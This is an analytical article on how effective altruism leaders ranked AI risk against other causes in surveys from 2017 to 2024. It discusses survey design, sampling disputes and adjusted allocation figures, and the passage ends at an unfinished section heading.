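# AI risk in the EA Leaders Forum and Coordination Forum surveys, 2017 to 2024

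## The meetings, and the first surveys of 2017 and 2018

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then acts on them. Its members disagree about which cause areas, or broad problems, should get money and work. Examples are global health, farm animal welfare and AI risk, the danger of catastrophe from advanced AI. Since 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, has held an invitation-only meeting for people who run or advise the movement's organisations. Surveys of the invitees show which causes this small group wanted the movement to back and how highly they ranked AI risk.

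Much of the disagreement is over whether to favor longtermist or near-term causes. People choose longtermist causes mainly for their effect on the long-run future. The usual examples are AI risk, biosecurity and work on other threats to humanity's survival. Near-term causes, such as malaria prevention and farmed animal welfare, aim to help people and animals alive now or soon. A third category, meta work, covers building the movement and researching which cause deserves priority.

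80,000 Hours, a London non-profit that gives career advice, ran the first surveys out of an interest in hiring. In August 2016 it asked 16 EA organisations what staff they needed, and it published the answers as *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). Respondents did not have to compare causes, and they mentioned AI researchers only in the open comments, alongside economists, biologists and policy experts.

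### The meeting and its changing name

The 2016 meeting had no particular topic, and 62 of about 100 invitees came. In 2017 the Centre focused the meeting on the movement's strategy, the health of its community and the risks to its future, and invited fewer people. Attendance that year must have been about 37, since 22 people filled in a side survey there and they made up roughly 60% of those present.

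The event was called the EA Leaders Forum until 2019. In *Mistakes we've made*, the Centre for Effective Altruism says that over time it disproportionately invited people from organisations with a longtermist outlook or a focus on global catastrophic risks, and that it should have stopped calling them "EA leaders" once they no longer represented the movement's leadership. The meeting became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum from 2022, according to the entry *Meta Coordination Forum* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The entry says the organisers changed the name to stress coordination and decision-making, while the Centre describes an event for building relationships and stimulating discussion, with no power to make decisions for the community.

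Most answers to the 2017 and 2018 surveys came from people at this meeting, which was held in Oakland, California, in both years. 80,000 Hours then emailed others to fill gaps, aiming for at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who strongly identified with EA. The 2017 survey had 38 respondents and a response rate of 86%. The 2018 survey had 37 respondents, and about a third of the people approached did not reply.

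### Four funds in place of causes

Neither survey produced a percentage for AI, because that question was first asked in 2019. 80,000 Hours instead asked about four charitable funds, which the Centre had set up for donors willing to pick a cause and let a specialist choose the charities. The launch post, *Introducing the EA Funds*, named Elie Hassenfeld as manager for global health and development and Lewis Bollard for animal welfare. Nick Beckstead managed the other two, for the long-run future and for building the movement. By the time of the surveys, these were called the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund.

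The second write-up, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), gives the wording. Respondents had to "Imagine a donation of $1,000 to the EA Community Fund" and then fill in the donations to the global health fund ($X), the Long-Term Future Fund ($Y) and the animal welfare fund ($Z) that would each be "equally as valuable for the world".

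Someone who wrote $20,000 for global health thought it would take twenty dollars there to do as much good as one dollar in the community fund. With the community fund fixed at 100, that gives global health a rating of 1,000 ÷ 20,000 × 100 = 5. An answer of $600 for the Long-Term Future Fund gives a rating of 1,000 ÷ 600 × 100, or about 167. A smaller sum gives a higher rating, which is easy to get backwards. Rob Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours, ran the 2017 survey and wrote it up in the organization's *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). He mentions there that many people answered one of the trickier questions in reverse, giving 1/x for x, but he doesn't say which question. If it was this one, a reversed answer would have turned a rating of 5 into one of 2,000.

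In the table below, a vote goes to whichever fund a respondent rated highest, split where funds tied.

| Fund | Votes, 2017 | Votes, 2018 | Median rating, 2017 | Median rating, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 11.75 | 18 | 100 | 167 |
| EA Community | 6.75 | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal Welfare | 1.75 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Global Health and Development | 2.75 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The near-term funds sat far below the other two in both years. Between 2017 and 2018, the Long-Term Future Fund went from level with the community fund to two-thirds above it, and its share of the votes rose from 51% to roughly 65%. The 2018 share is approximate because 80,000 Hours gives that year's sample as 27 in one place and 28 in another. The votes in its table add up to 28 and the percentages in an appendix fit 27, but the difference has little effect on the results.

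Respondents' ratings varied widely. In 2018 the tenth-percentile rating for the Long-Term Future Fund was 16 and the ninetieth was 283. The corresponding figures were 3 and 107 for animal welfare and 1 and 63 for global health, so even respondents unusually keen on global health tended to rate it below movement building. In 2017, 80,000 Hours found that individual views differed by five orders of magnitude. With this much variation, the medians are decent evidence of which way the group leaned but weak evidence of how strongly it leaned that way.

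### How much of this was about AI

A high rating for the Long-Term Future Fund is poor evidence that someone gave AI risk a high priority, because the fund existed to reduce global catastrophic risks in general, with a particular interest in those from advanced AI. Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, describes how the manager paid out all the money in that fund and a second one in a single round, two months after the June 2018 survey. Of the roughly $917,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a little over half ($488,994) went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does research on AI safety. The rest went to the Center for Applied Rationality ($174,021), the Centre for Effective Altruism for a project on global priorities research in universities ($162,537), and 80,000 Hours ($91,450). Beckstead thought a number of the grantees could have qualified for either fund.

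Wiblin warned in his 2017 write-up that the ratings may partly reflect confidence in the people running the funds. He also noted that Beckstead had less other money available for the long-run future and movement building than Hassenfeld and Bollard had for their fields. A respondent who thought the causes equally important could therefore still have valued an extra dollar for Beckstead more highly. One 2018 respondent, asked to imagine a better fund, proposed a longtermist one run by somebody "with more bandwidth than Nick Beckstead".

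Three quarters of those asked in 2018 rated the fund question 3 or 4 out of 4 as a guide to the value of people going to work in each area. The ratings therefore probably reflect views about longtermist causes, and not just about where to donate. However, they do not separate AI from biosecurity or anything else under the same heading.

AI comes up by name in the questions about people. Asked which kinds of talent EA as a whole would need more of, 14 respondents picked machine-learning or AI expertise in 2017 and 19 did in 2018. It rose from joint fourth on the list to third, behind government and policy experts in both years. This is a sign of interest in AI, but it doesn't measure how important respondents thought AI was as a cause. Philosophers came last both times, which 80,000 Hours attributed to the movement already having plenty of them.

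A new question in 2018 allowed a rough comparison between AI work and work on another longtermist cause, the only one in the two surveys with a figure for each. 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy, the movement's big grantmaker, should pay to add one suitable person to the community. The median answer was $2.5 million for someone able to get a job in technical AI safety research and $950,000 for someone able to get a policy research job on catastrophic biological risks. Only 18 people answered, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. 80,000 Hours also cautioned that the sums depended on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

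### Reese's objection and Wiblin's reply

The 2017 results were questioned as soon as they were published. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement on the EA Forum, Jacy Reese of the Sentience Institute, a think tank whose work spanned animal welfare and the far future, sorted the respondents by employer. Reese counted 14 from meta organisations, 12.5 from far-future ones, 3 from poverty and 1.5 from animal welfare (the halves are for the Sentience Institute itself), and guessed that the unaffiliated respondents would split similarly. Given this mix of respondents, it was unsurprising that meta and far-future work ranked highest.

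Although Reese had taken the survey and favoured far-future work, Reese objected to calling the result a survey of EA leadership. Reese thought groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation and The Humane League were as much a part of EA as some of the existential-risk groups on the list. A rule that favours organisations founded after the movement took shape will favour longtermist causes, because that field is newer. Even under that rule, the Good Food Institute should have been included, since its founders had built it explicitly on EA principles. Reese also noted that Wiblin and 80,000 Hours themselves strongly favoured the two winning areas.

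This reflected a worry about groupthink. People in EA place great value on adjusting their views towards those of the movement's leaders, and if the leaders have been doing the same with one another, a poll of them counts the same reasoning several times. Reese gave the example of two people who both prioritise the far future entirely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of how many beings might live in it. A survey would record two votes based on the same argument. Reese suggested asking leaders to rate the separate arguments and pieces of evidence instead.

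Wiblin answered that the survey was at least informative about the organisations in it, which the article listed near the start. Organisations qualified if they had helped found the movement, if their founders strongly identified with it, or if most of their current leaders did. Wiblin thought this was a natural grouping that left out the Against Malaria Foundation and Mercy for Animals. It also left out an AI safety group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so the rule did not exclude only groups working on near-term causes.

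Wiblin conceded other points. Wiblin thought the main flaw was the low participation of GiveWell, a large charity evaluator focused on global health. Its staff had supplied one vote and no figures because they did not have a clear enough view. Specialists in a single cause were generally more likely to skip the question, which could have biased the result. Wiblin agreed that the community should be wary of everyone crowding into the same causes, and hoped to get more answers from people doing direct work.

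Wiblin put more trust in the nine respondents who researched cause priorities for a living, and told Reese that their answers were much like everyone else's. That is only roughly right, because the nine gave the Long-Term Future Fund 5.75 of their votes, or 64%. Subtracting those from the total leaves 6 votes from the other 14 respondents, or 43% of theirs.

Reese's count fits the votes rather well. Meta and far-future organisations employed 85% of the respondents Reese could classify, and the two matching funds received 80% of the votes. But the count cannot show whether people's jobs shaped their views or their views led them to those jobs. Wiblin's write-up had already pointed out that most of the group, including Wiblin, started out in global development or animal welfare and later changed their minds. People who come to believe that the long-run future matters most will tend to take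 jobs working on it, so even a fairly drawn sample of them will look lopsided.

### The checks of 2018

A year later 80,000 Hours tried to find out how much the choice of respondents affected the result. The leaders' priorities differed from those in the 2017 EA Survey, which was open to anyone who identified with the movement and in which 41% of 1,450 people named poverty reduction as their top priority. 80,000 Hours offered some explanations that reflected well on the leaders, such as their longer exposure to the arguments for longtermism, and some less flattering ones, such as intellectual fashion, an incentive to believe surprising things and a habit of hiring people who already agreed. Another possibility was that the organisers had invited too many longtermists. Of the 2018 respondents, 10 worked on the long-term future, 8 on meta-research and 7 on movement building, compared with 4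 on animal welfare and 2 on poverty.

The first check gave each organisation one vote, shared among its respondents, so Open Philanthropy's four respondents together counted the same as GiveWell's one. The conclusions stayed much the same. This check adjusts for the number of respondents from each organisation, but it doesn't address Reese's main complaint, which was about which organisations were on the list.

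For the second check, 80,000 Hours wrote to 20 staff at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended at some point, who had thought of themselves as effective altruists before taking the job. Thirteen replied. Of the 11 who rated all four funds, six worked in animal welfare and five in global poverty. Their median ratings were 133 for the animal fund, 100 each for the Long-Term Future and community funds, and 33 for global health.

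About half of this group's votes (47%) went to the long-term or community fund over either near-term one. 80,000 Hours gave some weight to this, since nobody in the main sample who worked on the long-term future or on movement building preferred either near-term fund. The animal welfare and poverty staff voted very differently from each other, though. Animal welfare staff gave 64% of their votes to their own fund, and five of the six called global health the worst of the four. Poverty staff gave 40% to global health, 30% each to the long-term and community funds, and nothing to animal welfare, and half of their votes for the worst fund went to the Long-Term Future Fund. There were only five or six people on each side, so one different reply would have changed any of these shares a lot. All of them were committed to EA before they joined their charities, so their colleagues may not share their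 views.

80,000 Hours then pooled the two groups and took the result as some evidence that its finding was robust. The two near-term funds, animal welfare and global health, stayed at the bottom. But adding the eleven extra people lowered the Long-Term Future Fund's median from 167 to 100, level with the community fund, and raised animal welfare's from 10 to 23 and global health's from 5 to 10. The Long-Term Future Fund's median was about 17 times animal welfare's and 33 times global health's in the main sample, but only about four and ten times in the pooled sample.

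## The first percentages for AI, in 2019 and 2020

In the summer of 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours asked the people invited to that year's Leaders Forum roughly what percentage of the community's resources each cause should receive over the next five years. The answers provided the first percentages for AI. The survey defined resources as some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible donations from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the 1,000 or so most engaged people in the movement.

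This definition combines money and people, and it does not specify what fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding to imagine. A respondent thinking mainly about grants could reasonably answer differently from one thinking mainly about careers. The organisers had not estimated how the movement was currently dividing its resources, so nobody had a baseline. One reader of the results pointed out that an average of 3.5% for wild animal welfare meant 35 of the thousand people, when the main organisation in that field employed eight, most of them part-time. The reader suspected that respondents had ignored the practical difficulty of getting from the present to their ideal, and suggested paying more attention to the order of the causes than to the exact averages.

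The organisers declined to compare the answers with those from 2018 because the categories had changed too much. The question had also changed, from the value of an extra donation to how the movement should divide all its resources. The 2018 respondents had rated the Long-Term Future Fund far above global health, while the 2019 respondents gave global health about a fifth of what they gave all longtermist causes combined. These answers are compatible. Each cause runs short of good opportunities as its funding grows, so someone can think the next dollar does far more good in one cause and still want to divide the total among several.

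### Who answered, and what they gave to AI

The survey went to 56 people and 33 replied, most of them before the meeting began. Six worked at Open Philanthropy, four at the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research centre), three each at 80,000 Hours and the Centre, and two each at the Global Priorities Institute and the Effective Altruism Foundation. Animal Charity Evaluators, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, DeepMind, Effective Giving, the Good Food Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had one respondent each. Three more came from organisations so small that naming them would have identified the person, and the last three were large donors or advisers.

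On average they wanted 54.3% of resources to go to longtermist causes, 23.5% to near-term causes and 20.3% to meta work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, counted the remaining 2% as "other" in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (2020).

The survey had two options for AI, one for advanced AI arriving fairly soon and one for it taking longer. The organisers gave totals for the three broad groups but not for AI, so readers had to add the two figures themselves. One commenter put the total at about 30%. Another cited 18% for the shorter timelines, which would leave roughly 12% for the longer ones. Aaron Gertler, who wrote up the results for the Centre, remarked that no single option had averaged 20%, so the total must have been under 40%. Rethink Priorities, a research group, later took over the survey. Its *Meta Coordination Forum (2024)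 / Talent Need Survey* describes AI's share in 2019 as similar to the 2024 share of 26.8%, which also fits a total of about 30%.

AI was therefore the largest cause in 2019 by a wide margin, though this was hard to see because the survey split it into separate entries. Another question asked how likely it was that some neglected cause deserved more than 20% of the movement's resources. The 25 people who answered gave an average probability of 43%, with a median of 36.5%. Gertler later decided that 20% had been too high a threshold because it was above the share given to any option on the list, although AI would have been well above 20% as a single entry.

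Some of the respondents whose answers averaged 30% for AI worried that the movement was already overdoing it. Asked what EA might regret in five years, one wrote of "Overfunding or focusing too closely on AI work", and another thought AI would probably turn out to be "a damp squib". A third complained that the focus on AI frustrated people who had trouble contributing to it. Nobody counted how many respondents held such views.

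Almost everyone gave something to each of the three broad groups. Gertler thought the data were most useful for checking beliefs such as the one that the movement's leaders cared only about the long-run future. The median for wild animal welfare was also above zero; a median of zero would have been notable.

### The dispute over the invitations

The results came out on the EA Forum in November 2019, and much of the discussion there was about who had been asked. One commenter found it strange that the list included DeepMind and the Good Food Institute but not the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly or The Humane League. The commenter also doubted that averaging across causes made sense at all. Any rule for inviting people is fairly arbitrary, and people tend to want more resources for the cause they work on.

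Gertler mostly agreed and "wouldn't put much stock in the cause-area data", because most participants had probably answered very quickly and the numbers depended on the backgrounds of the people who were invited and had time to reply. The Centre had wanted attendees who tried to shape the direction of the whole movement, whatever their cause, and Gertler did not think the head of the Against Malaria Foundation would get much out of most of the sessions.

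A second commenter thought the post should have explained this aim when it listed the survey's weaknesses, and did not think the list of employers matched it. The organisations seemed to be mainly longtermist, with many focused on AI, and about half the respondents were in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. (The list bears this out if "London" includes Oxford and Cambridge.) Groups that prioritised global poverty were missing, and to a lesser extent so were animal groups. The commenter named seven organisations that would have fitted the stated purpose:

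- GiveWell
- LEAN, which supported local EA groups
- Charity Entrepreneurship
- Vegan Outreach
- Rethink Priorities
- One for the World
- Founders Pledge

The commenter worried about how people would use the figure for AI. A finding that EA leaders want 30% of resources to go to AI means something very different if the survey left out the leaders who favour other causes.

According to Gertler, people from three of the seven were invited but did not attend or did not fill in the survey. Another commenter reported that Rethink Priorities and LEAN had not been invited, although they had been in earlier years. If both accounts are right, some of the imbalance came from people not taking part, and some from the Centre's choice of whom to invite.

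The Centre would not name every organisation it had invited, so it is hard to say more. Some wanted to attend without a public link to EA, and naming only the others would have revealed them by elimination. One critic called this a bad reason to give up so much transparency, pointed out that nearly all the groups in question were openly part of the movement, and wondered whether it was the real reason. Gertler, who had been willing to answer yes or no for each organisation until one asked for privacy, replied that it was. Several organisations did have someone with a looser connection there, such as a board member or adviser whom the survey had listed under another employer. A Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee defended the arrangement, saying that organisations can reasonably differ over how closely they want the public to associate them with EA.

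Max Dalton, the Centre's interim director at the time of the meeting, gave the fullest account of how attendees were chosen. Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a long list with suggestions from outside advisers. Labenz, Dalton and their colleague Julia Wise each voted yes, no or maybe on every name, and Labenz made the final decision. Dalton expected their own networks had biased the result somewhat. The attendees were better described as people the Centre's staff thought it useful to bring together for a few days than as a definitive list of EA leaders. Dalton thought the post's title had encouraged readers to give the attendees' views too much weight.

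Dalton also said it was reasonable to be suspicious of the Centre on this subject, because it had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways". Dalton gave the example of an introductory handbook, which Dalton had published without consulting enough researchers from other causes and which probably contained too much about AI safety. Dalton suggested paying an independent contractor to find people who had spent more than two years working full-time on comparing causes, and surveying them instead.

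The critics were right about the sample. None of the named employers worked mainly on global poverty, though Open Philanthropy funded a good deal of that work. But respondents also supported fields other than their own. Global health received 10.9% in 2019 by Rethink Priorities' later calculation, slightly more than farm animal welfare at 9.5%, which did have specialists in the sample. If ten more people from the missing groups had replied and each had given AI only 10%, the average for AI would have dropped from 30% to roughly 25%. That is a sizeable change, but AI would probably still have come first.

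### The unreleased figures of 2020

The 2020 Coordination Forum was virtual, according to the EA Forum. The organisers surveyed the invitees again but never officially released the results. Todd already called them unpublished in the May 2020 post. The figures are public only because Todd summarised them in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021).

The table compares the 2020 figures with what is known about 2019. The 2019 column combines the organisers' totals, readers' comments and Rethink Priorities' later figures, so small differences between the columns mean little.

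| Cause | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | about 30% | 28% |
| Meta work | 20% | 23% |
| Global health or poverty | 11% | 9% |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 9% |
| Broad longtermist work | about 15%, together with other extinction risks | 9% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | included above | 4% |
| Animal welfare | 9.5% (farmed animals) | 8% |
| Other near-term work, such as mental health | not offered | 4% |
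| Scientific research | not offered | 3% |
| Other | 2%, plus 3.5% for wild animals | 4%, including wild animals |

"Broad longtermist work" covers attempts to improve humanity's long-run prospects without targeting one particular danger, for example by helping institutions make better decisions. It is the only cause for which 80,000 Hours reported how much the 2020 answers varied. The median was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 14%. The table gives 9% for this cause, so the 2020 column probably shows means. The column also adds up to 101%, which fits rounded means but would be something of a coincidence for medians. The summary doesn't give a range for AI or the number of respondents. A mean of 28% could come from broad agreement or from a few people who wanted to spend most of the money on AI.

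Todd warned that the 2020 meeting had a narrower focus than the Leaders Forum and "a greater concentration of staff from longtermist organizations", which may have influenced the results. AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks and broad longtermist work nevertheless received 50% in total, down from 54% the year before. The new near-term options may partly explain why the longtermist share did not rise. The 2019 list had no category for mental health or near-term work on climate change, an omission Todd had hoped the organisers would fix. In 2020, a category for these causes and scientific research together received 7%.

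80,000 Hours called the two years very similar and preferred the 2020 figures because their categories were easier to compare with estimates of actual spending. The AI averages differ by two points, which is too little to show that opinion had shifted. In a group of 33, one person changing their answer from 50% to 10% lowers the average by more than a point. The agreement between the years is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent groups, because the same organisation invited both and probably asked many of the same people.

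Neither the Centre nor 80,000 Hours appears to have published an allocation for 2021 or 2022. According to the EA Forum entry on the renamed meeting, it has taken place every year since 2016, with a survey each time, but only some of the results have been published. *The best EA Global yet?*, a review of the movement's 2021 conferences, estimates in a footnote that people made around 200 connections at a Coordination Forum, so a meeting probably took place that year. The next available figures are from 2023, and they cannot show whether any change since 2020 was gradual or sudden.

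## 47% in 2023 and 27% in 2024

The next known survey on how to divide the movement's resources was of people invited to the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum. On average, they wanted 46.6% to go towards reducing existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The average for AI was 28% in 2020 and 26.8% in 2024. Both the question and the group surveyed changed each time, so the differences may not reflect changes in support for work on AI risk.

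### Six purposes in 2023

The 2023 meeting took place near San Francisco in late September, ten months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. In *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), the Centre said that many programmes needed to rethink their plans because the crisis had eroded trust and public discussion of AI had grown rapidly. It tried to assemble guests "roughly representative of the meta work that is going on", from fundraising for effective charities to community building around existential risk. One reader of the partial guest list found only one person who worked mainly on animals. Another knew of many people building up the AI safety field who had not been invited.

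The organisers sent the survey to 45 people, and 41 replied, mostly in early August. The 38 who answered the question about causes divided the community's resources over the next five years among six things its work could be "in service of". AI received the largest share, followed by humans in the near term (13.8%), animals in the near term (12.1%), existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology (12%), the long-run future by means other than reducing existential risk (8.8%), and other existential risks (7%).

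Answers for AI had a standard deviation of 17.6 points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about one respondent in six gave AI more than 64%. The organisers also reported a standard deviation of 28.5 points for the three existential-risk options combined, which is almost exactly the sum of the three separate standard deviations. Adding them would be correct only if the people who gave more to one risk always gave more to the other two, so the true figure was probably smaller.

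Three respondents worried that EA resources were swinging too hard towards AI safety, and a few thought AI safety should become its own movement or cause area. Another feared that the community was not updating enough on AI progress. The organisers advised readers not to put much weight on the percentages, because the group had no special expertise in dividing resources between causes. They had also told people the survey would take about 30 minutes, which they later considered a significant underestimate.

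### A long list in 2024

Rethink Priorities worked on the 2024 survey with the Centre and 80,000 Hours. The meeting that September had two themes, EA's brand and its funding. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Rodriguez, Thomson and Labenz, 2024) explains that the Centre mainly wanted people who could make progress on those themes, and that a few guests were specialists in one of them rather than leaders of EA organisations. Of the 39 people who came, 25 took the survey.

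AI safety again came first, at 26.8%. Global health followed with 15.7%, farm animal welfare with 14.7%, building EA and related communities with 10.2%, and biosecurity with 8.2%. Most other causes received between 3% and 5%. Answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%, so the highest answer in 2024 was slightly below the 2023 average.

The two questions differed in several ways:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
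|---|---|---|
| What respondents divided | "resources" | "financial resources" |
| Options | Six purposes | A longer list of specific causes |
| Meta work | Separate question | On the same list |
| Setting | Online, before the meeting | 30 minutes during the meeting |
| Answers | 38 of 45 people approached | 25 of 39 people attending |

Rethink Priorities also asked about allocating "resources" in general among broad areas. Longtermist causes received 45.2%, near-term causes focused on animals 23.8%, and near-term causes focused on humans 22.6%. Because this question didn't specify financial resources, it can help show whether the word "financial" caused the fall.

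### Putting the years on one scale

Meta work is the easiest difference to adjust for. In 2023 the organisers asked about it separately, so respondents divided the full 100% among AI and other causes. In 2020 and 2024, meta work came out of the same 100%, leaving less for everything else. Dividing AI's share by the total excluding meta work makes the years more comparable. For 2020 that gives 28 ÷ (100 − 23), or 36%. In 2024, community building and cause prioritisation together received 15.7%, so AI's adjusted share is 26.8 ÷ 84.3, or 32%.

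The adjusted rows below are calculations made for this comparison, not figures published by the organisers.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unadjusted | about 30% | 28% | 47% | 27% |
| All longtermist causes, unadjusted | 54% | 50% | 74% | 45% |
| Meta work | 20% | 23% | 32% (separate question) | 16% |
| **AI, adjusted** | about 38% | 36% | 47% | 32% |
| **All longtermist causes, adjusted** | 68% | 65% | 74% | 49% |

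The adjustment cuts AI's rise between 2020 and 2023 from 19 points to 10, and its fall the following year from 20 points to 15. The longtermist figure for 2024 comes from the broad question, where the three areas add up to 91.6%. Dividing by that total assumes the remaining 8.4% went to meta work or to causes outside the three areas.

Another conversion almost removes the swing. When asked about meta work in 2023, respondents assigned 68.3% of resources to direct work. If meta work served the six purposes in the same proportions as direct work did, direct work on AI received 68.3% of 46.6%, or about 32% of all resources. With that figure for 2023, the unadjusted series for AI is 30%, 28%, 32%, 27%.

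This probably lowers the 2023 figure too much. Two of the three options in that question were kinds of meta work, which may have led people to give meta work more than they would have on a longer list. Several respondents were also unsure whether some activities, such as political advocacy on AI risk, were direct work or field-building. Still, the two conversions suggest that different treatment of meta work could account for roughly a quarter to three quarters of the fall in AI's share.

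Neither conversion can move individual projects between categories. A programme that trains AI safety researchers was clearly "in service of" reducing AI risk in 2023, but a 2024 respondent could have counted it under building "related communities". Cause prioritisation creates a smaller problem in the other direction. The 2023 organisers gave it as an example of work on the long-run future, so that purpose, one of the six, included some meta work. Removing that purpose would raise AI's 2023 share to 51%.

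The word "financial" could also have lowered AI's share in 2024. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2019 global health had 44% of the movement's funding but only 6% of its most engaged people, while AI had 10% of the funding and 18% of the people. Respondents thinking only about money might well have given more to global health and less to AI. Two people had commented in 2023 that funding should be split differently from labour.

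But the broad question in 2024 did not mention money, and its 45.2% for all longtermist causes was still below the 2023 figure for AI alone. Respondents could have counted AI as a near-term cause, since many people expect dangerous systems soon, but this was probably uncommon because the longtermist option explicitly included global catastrophic risks. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* also found that members of the wider community who rated AI risk highly allocated much more to a similar longtermist option.

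The choice of options may have mattered too. Four of the six purposes in 2023 were longtermist, so an even split would have given longtermist causes 67%, compared with 33% for an even split among the three broad areas in 2024. People who are unsure may drift towards an even split, which would push the longtermist total up in 2023 and down in 2024. But to explain the whole adjusted fall from 74% to 49%, an even split would have to determine about three quarters of the average answer, which is hard to believe when answers for longtermist causes in 2024 ranged from about 25% to 80%.

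### Different guests

Researchers often use the standard error to judge whether a difference between two averages could be chance. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For AI in 2023 it is 17.6 ÷ √38, or about 3 points, so a fall of 15 points looks very large by comparison.

However, the formula describes how much an average would vary across repeated random samples from a larger population, and the organisers chose these people themselves. Of the 45 people approached in 2023, 38 answered, so there is little left to estimate about what that group thought. The main danger in generalising to leaders across EA is a slanted guest list, which the formula doesn't account for. Inviting a thousand people in the same way would shrink the standard error without correcting any slant.

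The guests' answers were not fully independent either. In an anonymous survey run alongside the main 2023 survey, 23 people rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on its priorities, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4, so a change of view at Open Philanthropy could shift several answers at once.

The guest list changed a great deal between the two meetings. The Centre named 31 of the 43 people who planned to attend in 2023, and Rodriguez and colleagues named 31 guests for 2024. Only 14 names appear on both lists. Some unnamed guests may have attended both meetings, so the real overlap could be larger.

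New people probably do not account for the whole fall. Suppose that 11 of the 25 respondents in 2024 were returning guests, in line with the public lists, and that as a group they still held the 2023 average. That average is equivalent to about 39% for AI on the 2024 list, which included meta work. The 14 newcomers would then have had to average 17% to produce the published result. This is possible, since some respondents gave AI as little as 5%. But nobody gave AI more than about 45%, so for the returning guests to average 39%, their answers would have had to be unusually close together for a group whose views had varied so widely a year earlier. It is more likely that the strongest supporters of AI work in 2023 did not come back, did not fill in the survey, or answered differently when given a longer list.

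The 14 attendees who did not take the survey are unlikely to be the main explanation. To bring the 2024 average up to 39%, they would have had to give AI about 62% each.

The themes of the 2024 meeting make a shift in attendance away from AI plausible. Because the meeting was about diversifying EA's funding, the organisers had good reason to invite people who raise money from the public, and much of that money goes to global health and animal charities. But the organisers did not publish a breakdown of respondents by cause, so the size of this effect is unknown.

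### Changed minds

Changed minds are a better explanation for the rise before 2023 than for the fall after it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the 2020 and 2023 surveys, and made rapid progress in AI much harder to ignore. The guest lists also suggest that views really changed. The 2020 meeting leaned towards longtermist organisations, whereas the 2023 organisers tried to balance different kinds of meta work. That shift should have lowered AI's share, but the share rose by 10 points even after the first adjustment. The second adjustment leaves a rise of only 4 points, which is too small to interpret.

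Respondents in 2023 also thought it less likely than those in 2019 that there was a neglected cause deserving over 20% of resources. The average probability fell from 43% to 26%, and the median fell from 36.5% to 10%. This is consistent with the group having grown more confident in its main causes, although three people refused to answer because they found the question too poorly defined.

It is harder to see why the same people would have turned against AI work between August 2023 and September 2024. Pedersen and Moss found that the wider community's priority ratings for both AI and animal welfare rose between 2022 and 2024. Someone could have lowered AI's share without thinking the risk less important, for instance because they expected other funders to step in. Comparing the answers of people who took both surveys would help show how much of the drop came from people changing their minds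 and how much from a change in who attended, but the organisers did not publish such a comparison.

Rethink Priorities compared the 2024 allocations with those from 2019, which was sensible because the 2023 question was so different. AI's share was similar in the two years. Global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% and farm animal welfare from 9.5% to 15.2%, while cause prioritisation fell from 9.4% to 5.5% and most other causes also fell. (The 2024 figures for global health and farm animal welfare are half a point higher here than in the main results, perhaps because Rethink Priorities rescaled them to match the 2019 categories.) The gains for these two near-term causes therefore came from meta work and smaller causes rather than from AI. The guest list could also explain part of this change, since it lacked global poverty groups in 2019.

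### The repeated statements about AI safety

The organisers asked about AI safety in another way that is easier to compare. In both 2023 and 2024, respondents rated their agreement with the same statements on a seven-point scale. These were the averages in 2023:

| Statement, paraphrased | Average, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 |
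| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas | 5.4 |
| Top universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |
| EA should promote AI safety ideas more than its other ideas | 4.5 |

Only the last of these changed significantly. Agreement that AI safety ideas should get more promotion than other EA ideas fell by over a point, from slightly above the middle of the scale to slightly below it. Rethink Priorities gives a p-value of 0.002, meaning that if both groups were random samples from populations with the same average view, a gap at least this large would arise about twice in a thousand comparisons. The result remains significant after a common correction for testing six statements, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The samples were too small to reliably detect modest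 changes in the other five.

Because the statement stayed the same, this fall is good evidence that wording does not explain everything. It is weaker evidence about how much money or work respondents thought AI should receive. Someone can want to spend heavily on AI safety and still think that EA should present itself as a movement with several causes, especially at a meeting about its brand. Respondents in 2024 still agreed that most EA outreach should include AI safety. They also strongly favoured bringing people from outside EA into the field, which suggests that they had not lost interest in it.

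The 2024 group was divided about promotion. Those who agreed with putting AI safety first mostly agreed only somewhat, while those who disagreed tended to disagree more strongly. Rethink Priorities cautions that the fall since 2023 may reflect a different set of invitees rather than a change in what decision-makers believed. We can't use the p-value to tell which is right because, like the standard error, its formula assumes random samples, and the organisers chose their guests for different purposes in the two years.

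## How the numbers were used in arguments about EA and AI

### Do the leaders speak for the community?

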